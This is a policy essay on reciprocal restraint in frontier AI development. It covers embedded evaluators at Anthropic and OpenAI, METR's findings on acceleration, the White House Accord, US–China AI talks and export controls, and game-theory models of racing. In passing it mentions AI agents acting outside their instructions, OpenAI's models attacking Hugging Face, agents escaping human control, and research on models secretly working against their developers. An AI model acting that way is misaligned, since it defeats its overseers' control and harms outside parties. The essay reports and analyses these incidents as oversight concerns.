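| November 22 | OpenAI publishes data on how fast its base models are improving | Outsiders can analyze the figures but not confirm them |
| November 30 | Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait and delays a training run | Rivals have had only days to respond |
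| December 3 | Six companies accept deadlines under the Accord | The first deadline is December 31 |

### Amodei's offer and the first replies

Dario Amodei made the offer in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its own successors. Several incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions had also alarmed him. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to make models safer.

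Amodei's plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei notes that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

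Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that outside evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They could also publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do likewise. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the general direction. Such an endorsement commits a company to almost nothing, so outsiders could later check only Altman's reply against his company's actions.

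The offer follows Osgood's method in several ways. Anthropic announced it publicly, explained its purpose, and chose a step it could take alone and later reverse. But Osgood wanted the rival to choose its own response, and Amodei called on governments to require other companies to match the step.

Hosting evaluators does not slow down training. A company that meant to keep racing could still do it, so by Kydd's standard the step is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept limits on its pace. It is stronger evidence that Anthropic is willing to let others watch. The company had other reasons to act that week. One of its researchers had just resigned publicly, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and Nolan reports that American politicians were discussing urgent regulation.

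Amodei has his own explanation of why rivals copy such steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Once a few have done this, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company may match a rival's step to keep its staff, even if it doesn't trust the rival. This could help start a sequence of reciprocal steps, but would probably help less with later steps that employees cannot see or that reduce the value of employees' shares.

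### The White House Accord

On September 29, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, jointly making a set of voluntary commitments to the government. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators."

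Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Google, Meta and SpaceX have now promised some outside checking too. Anyone will be able to see whether they have hired an auditor by the deadline, but it will be harder to tell whether the auditor can examine anything important.

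A joint promise means no company has to go first, but it can give a company that promised more a lower standard to meet. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge of September 12. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI may well have met the Accord's terms, but sees the omission as a sign that the company was retreating from Altman's stronger promise.

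### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace and could use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

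Part of this work began before the pledge. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) dates METR's assessment from August 12, a month before Amodei's essay, to October 29. The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The September commitment was therefore a smaller step than it seemed, because Anthropic already had some experience of this kind of scrutiny when it promised to make it permanent.

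The results appeared on November 5 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. Anthropic was speeding up after asking everyone to slow down, a contrast Scripps News draws in the title of *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The finding supported Amodei's warning about acceleration, but it also gave suspicious rivals a reason to doubt that Anthropic itself would slow down.

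METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that a higher true figure seemed plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version pointed to a factor of 1.97, which the evaluators thought was more informatively described as "roughly two" than as "less than two."

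The difference of 0.03 matters only because Anthropic was near a threshold. In METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rival relying on the public report would not have learned how close Anthropic was to the threshold. This is the best evidence so far that embedded evaluators can find useful information that a company has not disclosed.

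### Why Anthropic removed the evidence

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

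Anthropic could argue that it kept its September promise, because removing evidence is different from editing a conclusion. The difference is smaller for outsiders, who know what METR concluded and that some of the evidence is missing, but cannot judge whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Six weeks before METR's report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, warned against relying on verdicts alone. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety because companies' safety claims are too imprecise to confirm or disprove. She wants evaluators to behave more like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Other researchers could then judge the evaluators, and companies would find it harder to get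 away with choosing friendly ones.

Cotra also writes that companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, since sharing details privately with a competitor is hard both socially and legally. Those documents rarely contain enough detail for another company to try the methods on its own models. A proposed industry standards body would have the same problem, because it could not write a useful standard without knowing what the companies do and how well it works.

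Anthropic's reason for the redactions is hard to dismiss, though. A description of how AI is speeding up the company's research might help OpenAI do the same. Khrushchev had a similar objection to nuclear inspectors. Rivals might reduce this problem by using the same evaluator, which could tell each, without passing on the details, whether the other was keeping a promise. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could perhaps do this. Both companies would then have to trust METR with their secrets and accept its word about their rival.

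### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI set out its own ideas first. On September 22 it published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it also means that rivals would learn of a broken commitment later than the assessors do, which lengthens the detection lag.

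On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own task:

- **Apollo Research** is studying whether models might secretly work against their developers. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **Goodfire** analyzes the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.
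- **METR** will look for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment will concern OpenAI's monitoring systems.
- **Transluce** is reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation. It will work on site for six weeks, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.

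The next table compares the terms at the two companies. Google, Meta and SpaceX have until December 31 to hire their auditors, so it is too early to compare their terms.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Models, data, code and staff, according to what each assessment needs |
| Duration | Ongoing, under the September pledge | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo Research |
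| Independence | METR took no payment; evaluators should hold no shares in the company | Assessors disclose conflicts of interest and observe cooling-off periods |
| Publication | METR publishes its own conclusions | Apollo Research will publish two reports; Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Redactions | Anthropic can remove anything not already public, and METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable; Apollo Research can explain the effect |

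Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule guards against publishing office rumors as facts, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what Apollo Research can publish from the people most likely to know about a broken promise.

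Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI let them in voluntarily. He still concludes that the program does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised.

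The criticism is fair. A six-week stay covers less than an eighth of a year, and a four-month stay covers a third. Assessors can study records from earlier months, but a company that knows when they will leave can postpone whatever it does not want them to see. Narrow access has one advantage, because an assessor with a precise question and the right data may answer it better than a general observer would. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, on the importance of expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and by Osgood's standards it would be a reasonable first answer if the company went on to widen it.

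OpenAI next took a step that its rivals had not requested. On November 22, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), it published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its base models predict text they have not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz called the release an "excellent sign." METR soon used the data to make its own estimate of how fast progress was accelerating, which outsiders could not do with Anthropic's redacted evidence. Competitors could learn from the figures how quickly OpenAI was improving, but not how. OpenAI cannot take back the release, but the release does not commit it to publishing future results.

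### Whether invited evaluators can police a company

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the comparison because banks accept supervisors only when the law requires it and allows heavy fines. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

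Much of Karpf's argument is about money. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator with the same skills who earned $80,000 would eventually apply for a job there. If evaluators earned as much as the employees, the money would have to come from people who had invested heavily in the company. He expects evaluators either to move back and forth between evaluating the company and working for it, or to be less capable than the people they are watching.

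*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a more specific case against METR. METR has few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The rules for financial auditors would generally treat having lived with or dated someone at the audited company as a conflict of interest.

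Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to address some of these concerns. Anthropic wants evaluators to be financially and operationally independent, and OpenAI's cooling-off periods should make it harder for assessors to move straight into a job there. METR's November reports are also some evidence against capture, since its staff publicly disputed Anthropic's description of its own progress. But METR reported no scandal, and the disagreement did not require Anthropic to stop anything. A finding that threatened a major release would be a much harder test of METR's independence.

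Karpf and Gyges are right that METR cannot enforce anything, but an exchange of small steps requires less than enforcement. If an evaluator loses its access or reports a breach, rivals can withdraw their own concessions. To do so, they must believe the evaluator's reports, and the evaluator must be able to tell them when its access has ended. For a similar reason, Apollo Research treats its right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement. A government could add fines, but even without them, a company cannot expel its evaluators unnoticed if they are free to speak about it.

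### Fourteen days

Anthropic took its second round of steps on November 30. It will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, and it has delayed a training run. Amodei presents the company's actions as first steps toward following rules that he would like Congress to adopt. Under the five principles he outlines, companies would have to assess the risks of their models, accept tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also pace development and set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself.

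Unlike the first, these steps limit what Anthropic does with its models. They are also much harder for outsiders to check. A rival cannot see which models Anthropic's researchers are using, or when the company originally planned to start the delayed run. An evaluator with employee-like access could check both, which is why Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pace.

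The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait trivial. How much the wait matters depends on how quickly one generation of models follows another. The table assumes that a company can do no useful work on the next generation during the wait.

| Days needed for each generation | Days including the wait | Reduction in pace |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 194 | 7% |
| 90 | 104 | 13% |
| 30 | 44 | 32% |
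| 14 | 28 | 50% |

These are upper limits, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with older models during the wait. At six months per generation, Häggström is right. The wait would matter much more if AI began to produce its own successors every few weeks, which is the situation Amodei most wants to prevent. A fixed wait therefore works better as a safeguard against sudden acceleration than as a way to slow progress now.

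Two weeks is also very little time for outsiders to examine a model. METR's assessment of Anthropic lasted 78 days, and Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. In two weeks, evaluators could run tests they had prepared in advance and perhaps catch an obvious problem, but they could hardly match either of those investigations.

Amodei also proposes that the law require a wait. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait puts it at a disadvantage if its rivals use their new models immediately, and the company can drop it at any time. A legal wait would apply to its American competitors too, so each could accept a longer one without falling behind the others. It would not bind Chinese developers, so the American companies' lead over them limits how long the wait could safely be.

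David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, thinks Anthropic is seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve its own interests. Karpf is similarly suspicious, but he concludes that the government should regulate the industry more forcefully. He observes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." This is an attractive bargain for the leading company, and the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 favored the United States in the same way.

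The endorsements from Altman, Musk and Hassabis count somewhat against Sacks's charge, because they run competing companies and would have little reason to support rules that favored only Anthropic. But all four companies could gain from requirements that smaller developers cannot afford. A better test would be whether Anthropic accepts a rule that burdens it more than its rivals. The 14-day wait is such a rule while only Anthropic follows it, though the burden is small. The delayed run might be a larger sacrifice, but to judge that, rivals would need to know how long the delay was and whether Anthropic had other reasons for it.

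## First AI steps between the United States and China

No Chinese developer took part in the exchange of steps among AI companies in late 2026. A limit on the pace of AI development that covered both countries would probably need their governments' support, and since 2024 those governments have taken only a few small steps. They have promised to talk, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep people in charge of some military decisions, but neither has promised to slow down.

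| Date | What the two sides promised | What it required them to give up | Could the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | To discuss AI risks in Geneva | Almost nothing | Yes |
| November 2024 | To keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | Very little | No |
| September 2026 | To hold an AI dialogue, with another round in November | Almost nothing | Yes |
| September 2026 | To set up a channel for AI incidents | Some secrecy, each time a side sends a warning | Only if it learns of an incident some other way |
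| November 2026 | To involve humans in military decisions that use AI | Unclear, because accounts of the promise differ | No |

### From Geneva to Lima

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. They issued no joint statement. In its account of the meeting, the United States mentioned concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China, in its own account, objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology. The officials did not meet again while Biden was in office.

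The next step looked more like one of Osgood's unilateral initiatives. The United States, Britain and France had already promised that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024, an American official publicly invited China and Russia to make the same promise. Biden and Xi affirmed the principle in Lima that November, and both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting.

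China's answer came six months later. The commitment required little sacrifice, since hardly any government would want a machine to start a nuclear war without its approval. Outsiders also had no way to verify it. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show whether an officer or a computer program would order the launch.

The talks on AI then lapsed for most of two years. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the two countries soon entered a trade war. When he and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they made "incremental progress" on de-escalation, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

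### The dialogue and the incident channel

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese teams discussed AI again during trade talks in September 2026. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

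*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are almost identical. Washington calls the technology "Super Intelligence," or SI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. But the Chinese government kept "AI" in its text, as did the state news agency Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026," while Beijing said "in November 2026."

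Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. A hotline lets leaders talk during a crisis they both know about, whereas the AI channel is most useful when one side reveals something the other has not noticed. A government would have reasons to keep quiet, since a warning might expose a security failure or an unannounced capability. It also could not warn of incidents its companies had missed, as OpenAI at first missed its own models' attack on Hugging Face.

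The governments have not published rules for using the channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it should cover AI agents that escape human control, among other risks, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* ("China and the US to restart AI safety dialogue in Shenzhen," 2026). Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that in mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

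The most detailed public proposal came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss") reproduces it. Under the proposal, the two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side failed to report. A deadline and a penalty would make reporting a commitment rather than a courtesy, but the other side would still have to find out about an incident to know that the commitment had been broken.

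### Three accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

On November 10, Bessent said Washington expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the two sides made no commitment to slow AI development. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

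Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent announced an agreement on military AI but described it in two different ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." If a human ordered an operation and a drone then chose its own targets, that would break the first promise but perhaps not the second.

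Trump described the outcome more broadly, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump," 2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the article does not mention military decisions or joint rules. It also uses "super intelligence" for Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" for Xi's.

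Beijing may still have agreed to what Bessent described, since such accounts leave things out. But after Lima both governments had published the nuclear commitment, so each could hold the other to it. Washington has much less to cite if China interprets the Shenzhen promise differently. Neither side has explained how the promise will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

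It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November round. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, but neither his remarks afterward nor Xinhua's account mentioned any result. On November 24, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026) still described the next round as scheduled for that month. In the article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested that the two countries discuss next what developers must do before releasing a system.

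### Chips and rare earths

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centers. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022 and has repeatedly extended the restrictions. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* reports that in April 2025 Washington banned even the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other minerals that manufacturers need.

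The two governments later traded some of these measures away. In November 2025 China promised to end its controls on rare earths and its retaliation against American chip companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The United States delayed a rule against affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies until November 10, 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. Washington also allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. At the September summit the leaders extended their trade truce by two months, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), although Washington was still asking for rare earth shipments to return to "appropriate levels."

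This trade truce resembles incremental reciprocal commitment more than the AI agreements do. Each side gives up something it values, companies soon notice if the chips or minerals stop arriving, and either side can restore its controls. But the truce has not led to deeper cooperation on AI, and each government keeps its restrictions ready for the next dispute.

*A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) argued that American export controls had blocked progress on international AI safety and would continue to do so. The agreements of 2026 count against the strongest form of this claim, because the two governments reached them with many controls still in place. But the agreements were shallow, and the controls may be a bigger obstacle to anything that requires China to open its laboratories or data centers, because Beijing would have to accept American inspectors while Washington was trying to limit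 what China could build.

### How long American companies could slow down alone

American supporters of pacing often assume that US companies can slow down only while they remain ahead of China. If Chinese developers keep advancing at the US companies' previous pace, and the US companies slow to half that pace, the US lead shrinks by half a month every month. The table shows how many months pass before Chinese developers catch up.

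| American lead at the start | Americans slow by 25% | Americans slow by 50% | Americans stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 months | 28 | 14 | 7 |
| 14 months | 56 | 28 | 14 |

However slightly American companies slow down, the total delay can't exceed their original lead before Chinese companies catch up. With a seven-month lead, they could slow down by 25% for 28 months, which would put them seven months behind where they would otherwise have been.

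The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Dario Amodei wanted an extra year or two for safety work. If Epoch AI's average still holds, American companies could not delay development by even one year without losing their lead, unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

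The American lead could last longer if a slower frontier also slowed Chinese developers, who learn from American models and publications. If an American slowdown of 50% reduced the Chinese pace by 20%, a seven-month lead would last about 23 months and allow almost a year of delay. American companies also have much more computing power, which would help them recover if they started racing again. In an early 2025 Epoch AI survey of large AI computing clusters, the United States had about 75% of the total performance covered, and China had 15%. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, but he was defending the export controls at the time.

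The controls create a dilemma for supporters of pacing. They protect the lead that would let American companies slow down safely, but they also give China a reason to distrust a proposal to pace AI together, because pacing while the United States stays ahead would lock in China's disadvantage.

### What Beijing and other governments propose

The Chinese government set out its own program for governing AI in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The initiative supports testing AI systems and grading them by risk, keeping them under human control, and giving every country an equal right to develop them. It opposes "exclusive groups" and the use of technological monopolies or unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain, an obvious reference to American export controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China would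 like to host in Shanghai.

These proposals serve China's interests. An equal right to develop AI would mean an end to the chip controls, and a large organization in Shanghai would give Beijing influence over the rules. Under Amodei's plan, democracies would agree on standards and limits among themselves before approaching authoritarian governments, and the Chinese government could easily see these democracies as one of the exclusive groups it opposes.

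Some leading Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In Beijing in March 2024, researchers including Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined Western colleagues in calling for several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In 2026, Amodei asked Congress for a limit on self-improvement close to this one, so at least some experts in both countries want similar rules. Fortune reported that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts agreed in September as an effort to make the relationship's stability "more durable and institutionalized."

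Other governments also want a say in how frontier AI is controlled. On September 22, 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists their requests. They want companies to be required to test models before release and give outside experts enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to consider a new international body that would verify compliance and convene states when AI reached agreed levels of capability.

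The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. China's absence is notable because it usually favors a central role for the UN. The 21 countries can regulate models sold in their own markets, but they cannot control how fast competing companies elsewhere develop AI.

### How a leading state could show restraint

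If the United States kept its lead and built far more powerful AI than anyone else, other governments might fear for their survival and attack first. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could prevent this. By restraint they mean a US decision not to threaten its adversaries' existence even if its AI made that easy. This would not require the United States to slow its AI development or share anything.

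A promise of this kind is hard to believe for two reasons. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a state's behavior today may reveal little about what it would do once nobody could stop it. The second, which they call the type shift problem, is that the state's aims may change, because new leaders take office or the old ones become more ambitious as domination comes within reach.

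Many costly signals fail for the same reasons. Suppose avoiding a war is worth 10 to a restrained state. An aggressive state gains the same 10 and also keeps the chance to dominate its rivals later, which it values at 50. If a public gesture that requires giving up 8 would prevent a war, both states will make it, and their rivals cannot tell them apart. The aggressive state would give up even more than the restrained one. This is a severe version of the patient cheat's strategy in the theory of starting small.

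A deposit could work better. A state would place assets worth more than 50 in escrow and lose them only if it attacked. A restrained state would get its deposit back, and an aggressive one would no longer profit from attacking. Patell and Guest consider such mechanisms among the more promising, but also unfamiliar and speculative. The deposit might have to be enormous, and its value could shrink if AI made the state vastly richer. Someone would also have to hold the assets where the most powerful state in the world could not seize them.

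The strongest assurance would be to make an attack impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. American developers might build AI that lacked the most threatening capabilities or refused to use them against other countries. But nobody knows how to make AI refuse reliably, and a harmless system might help design a dangerous successor. Rivals would also need intrusive verification to prove that the United States had no secret systems.

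Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducing a rival's fear than about eliminating it. Suppose Beijing sees a 40% chance that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that, if so, the United States would gain it first, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy China's independence. The combined risk is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. If diplomacy and weaker assurances lowered the chance that the United States would use its advantage this way to 20%, the combined risk would fall to 4%. That might be enough to prevent an attack, even though China would still have many doubts.

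They suggest combining several modest measures for this purpose. Regular talks would give Beijing some evidence of American intentions, although private assurances are easy to give without meaning them. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Company policies matter because foreign governments may not distinguish them from official ones. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power.

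Critics object that such assurances are concessions to an adversary. Patell and Guest answer that the United States would benefit too, because a war with a near-equal rival would do the country severe harm even if it won. They note that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory.

The argument for the United States taking the first steps is convincing for measures that leave American defenses intact. Promising to respect China's survival does not stop the United States from defending itself or its allies, and China could gain little by exploiting the promise. The argument is weaker for removing capabilities from American AI, because a rival that kept them might gain an advantage. Chinese leaders could also read a one-sided sacrifice as a sign of fear and take more risks over Taiwan. The most far-reaching restraints would therefore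 need a matching commitment from China, and each government would need a way to check the other's AI.

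## What a cheater could gain in AI and what can be verified

Neither the leading AI companies nor the American and Chinese governments have agreed on a joint limit that a side would benefit from breaking. If they do, it will hold only as long as each side has less to gain from cheating than from complying. That depends on what a side could gain by racing in secret and how soon the others would find out.

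### Which dilemma the rivals face

Advocates of racing usually describe AI as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this view before criticizing it. The view assumes that human-level general AI (AGI) is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who controls it, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. In the paper's illustration, a side gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other side races. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does.

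Katzke and Futerman start from similar assumptions and conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. They argue that AI could give one state a decisive military advantage only if it improved so suddenly that others had no time to catch up or intervene. But developers are also most likely to lose control of a system that improves that fast, so a government that believes AI could give it this advantage also has reason to believe it could lose control.

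Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum meant only the ranking of the outcomes to count, but their numbers can illustrate how beliefs turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. If racing alone adds a probability *q* of catastrophe, and a catastrophe is as bad as losing the race, racing alone is worth 4(1 − *q*) on average. When *q* is above 25%, this is less than the 3 from mutual restraint, and the game becomes a trust dilemma. The table gives the threshold for other beliefs.

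| | Catastrophe is as bad as losing (0) | Catastrophe is much worse (−10) |
|---|---|---|
| Winning alone is worth 4 | 25% | 7% |
| Winning alone is worth 8 | 63% | 28% |

Published estimates of the danger fall on both sides of these thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe, and a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. These figures cover all the risk from advanced AI, so the part that one side adds by racing alone must be smaller. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five largely separate dangers, including loss of control, misuse and preventive war. If each had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about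 23%.

Companies are probably closer to a prisoner's dilemma than governments are. A company keeps the revenue from a faster release, while everyone shares the risk. Companies also act out of fear. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he is in the race because he believes it would happen without him. Reassurance might persuade a developer who races only for that reason, but not one who also wants the rewards of winning.

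Verification has to be stricter in a prisoner's dilemma than in a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side needs only enough confidence that the other is complying, and Katzke and Futerman argue that far from perfect checks could provide it. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a side that is certain of its rival's good faith gains by cheating, unless it would be caught quickly and suffer a real loss. An agreement that can withstand a prisoner's dilemma will also work in a trust dilemma, so rivals who are unsure which they face have reason to prepare for the prisoner's dilemma. But stricter checks expose more secrets, which may stop the rivals from agreeing at all.

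### How a race wears down safety

A race also involves many smaller decisions about how much safety to give up. *Racing to the precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models these decisions. In the model, each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability of a catastrophe is then 1 minus the winner's safety level.

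The result depends on enmity, *e*, which is how much a team dislikes a safe victory by its rival. At 0, the rival's victory is as good as its own, and at 1 it is as bad as a catastrophe. If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of catastrophe is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. Reducing hostility, as Osgood proposed, would therefore lower the risk in this model even if nobody agreed to a limit.

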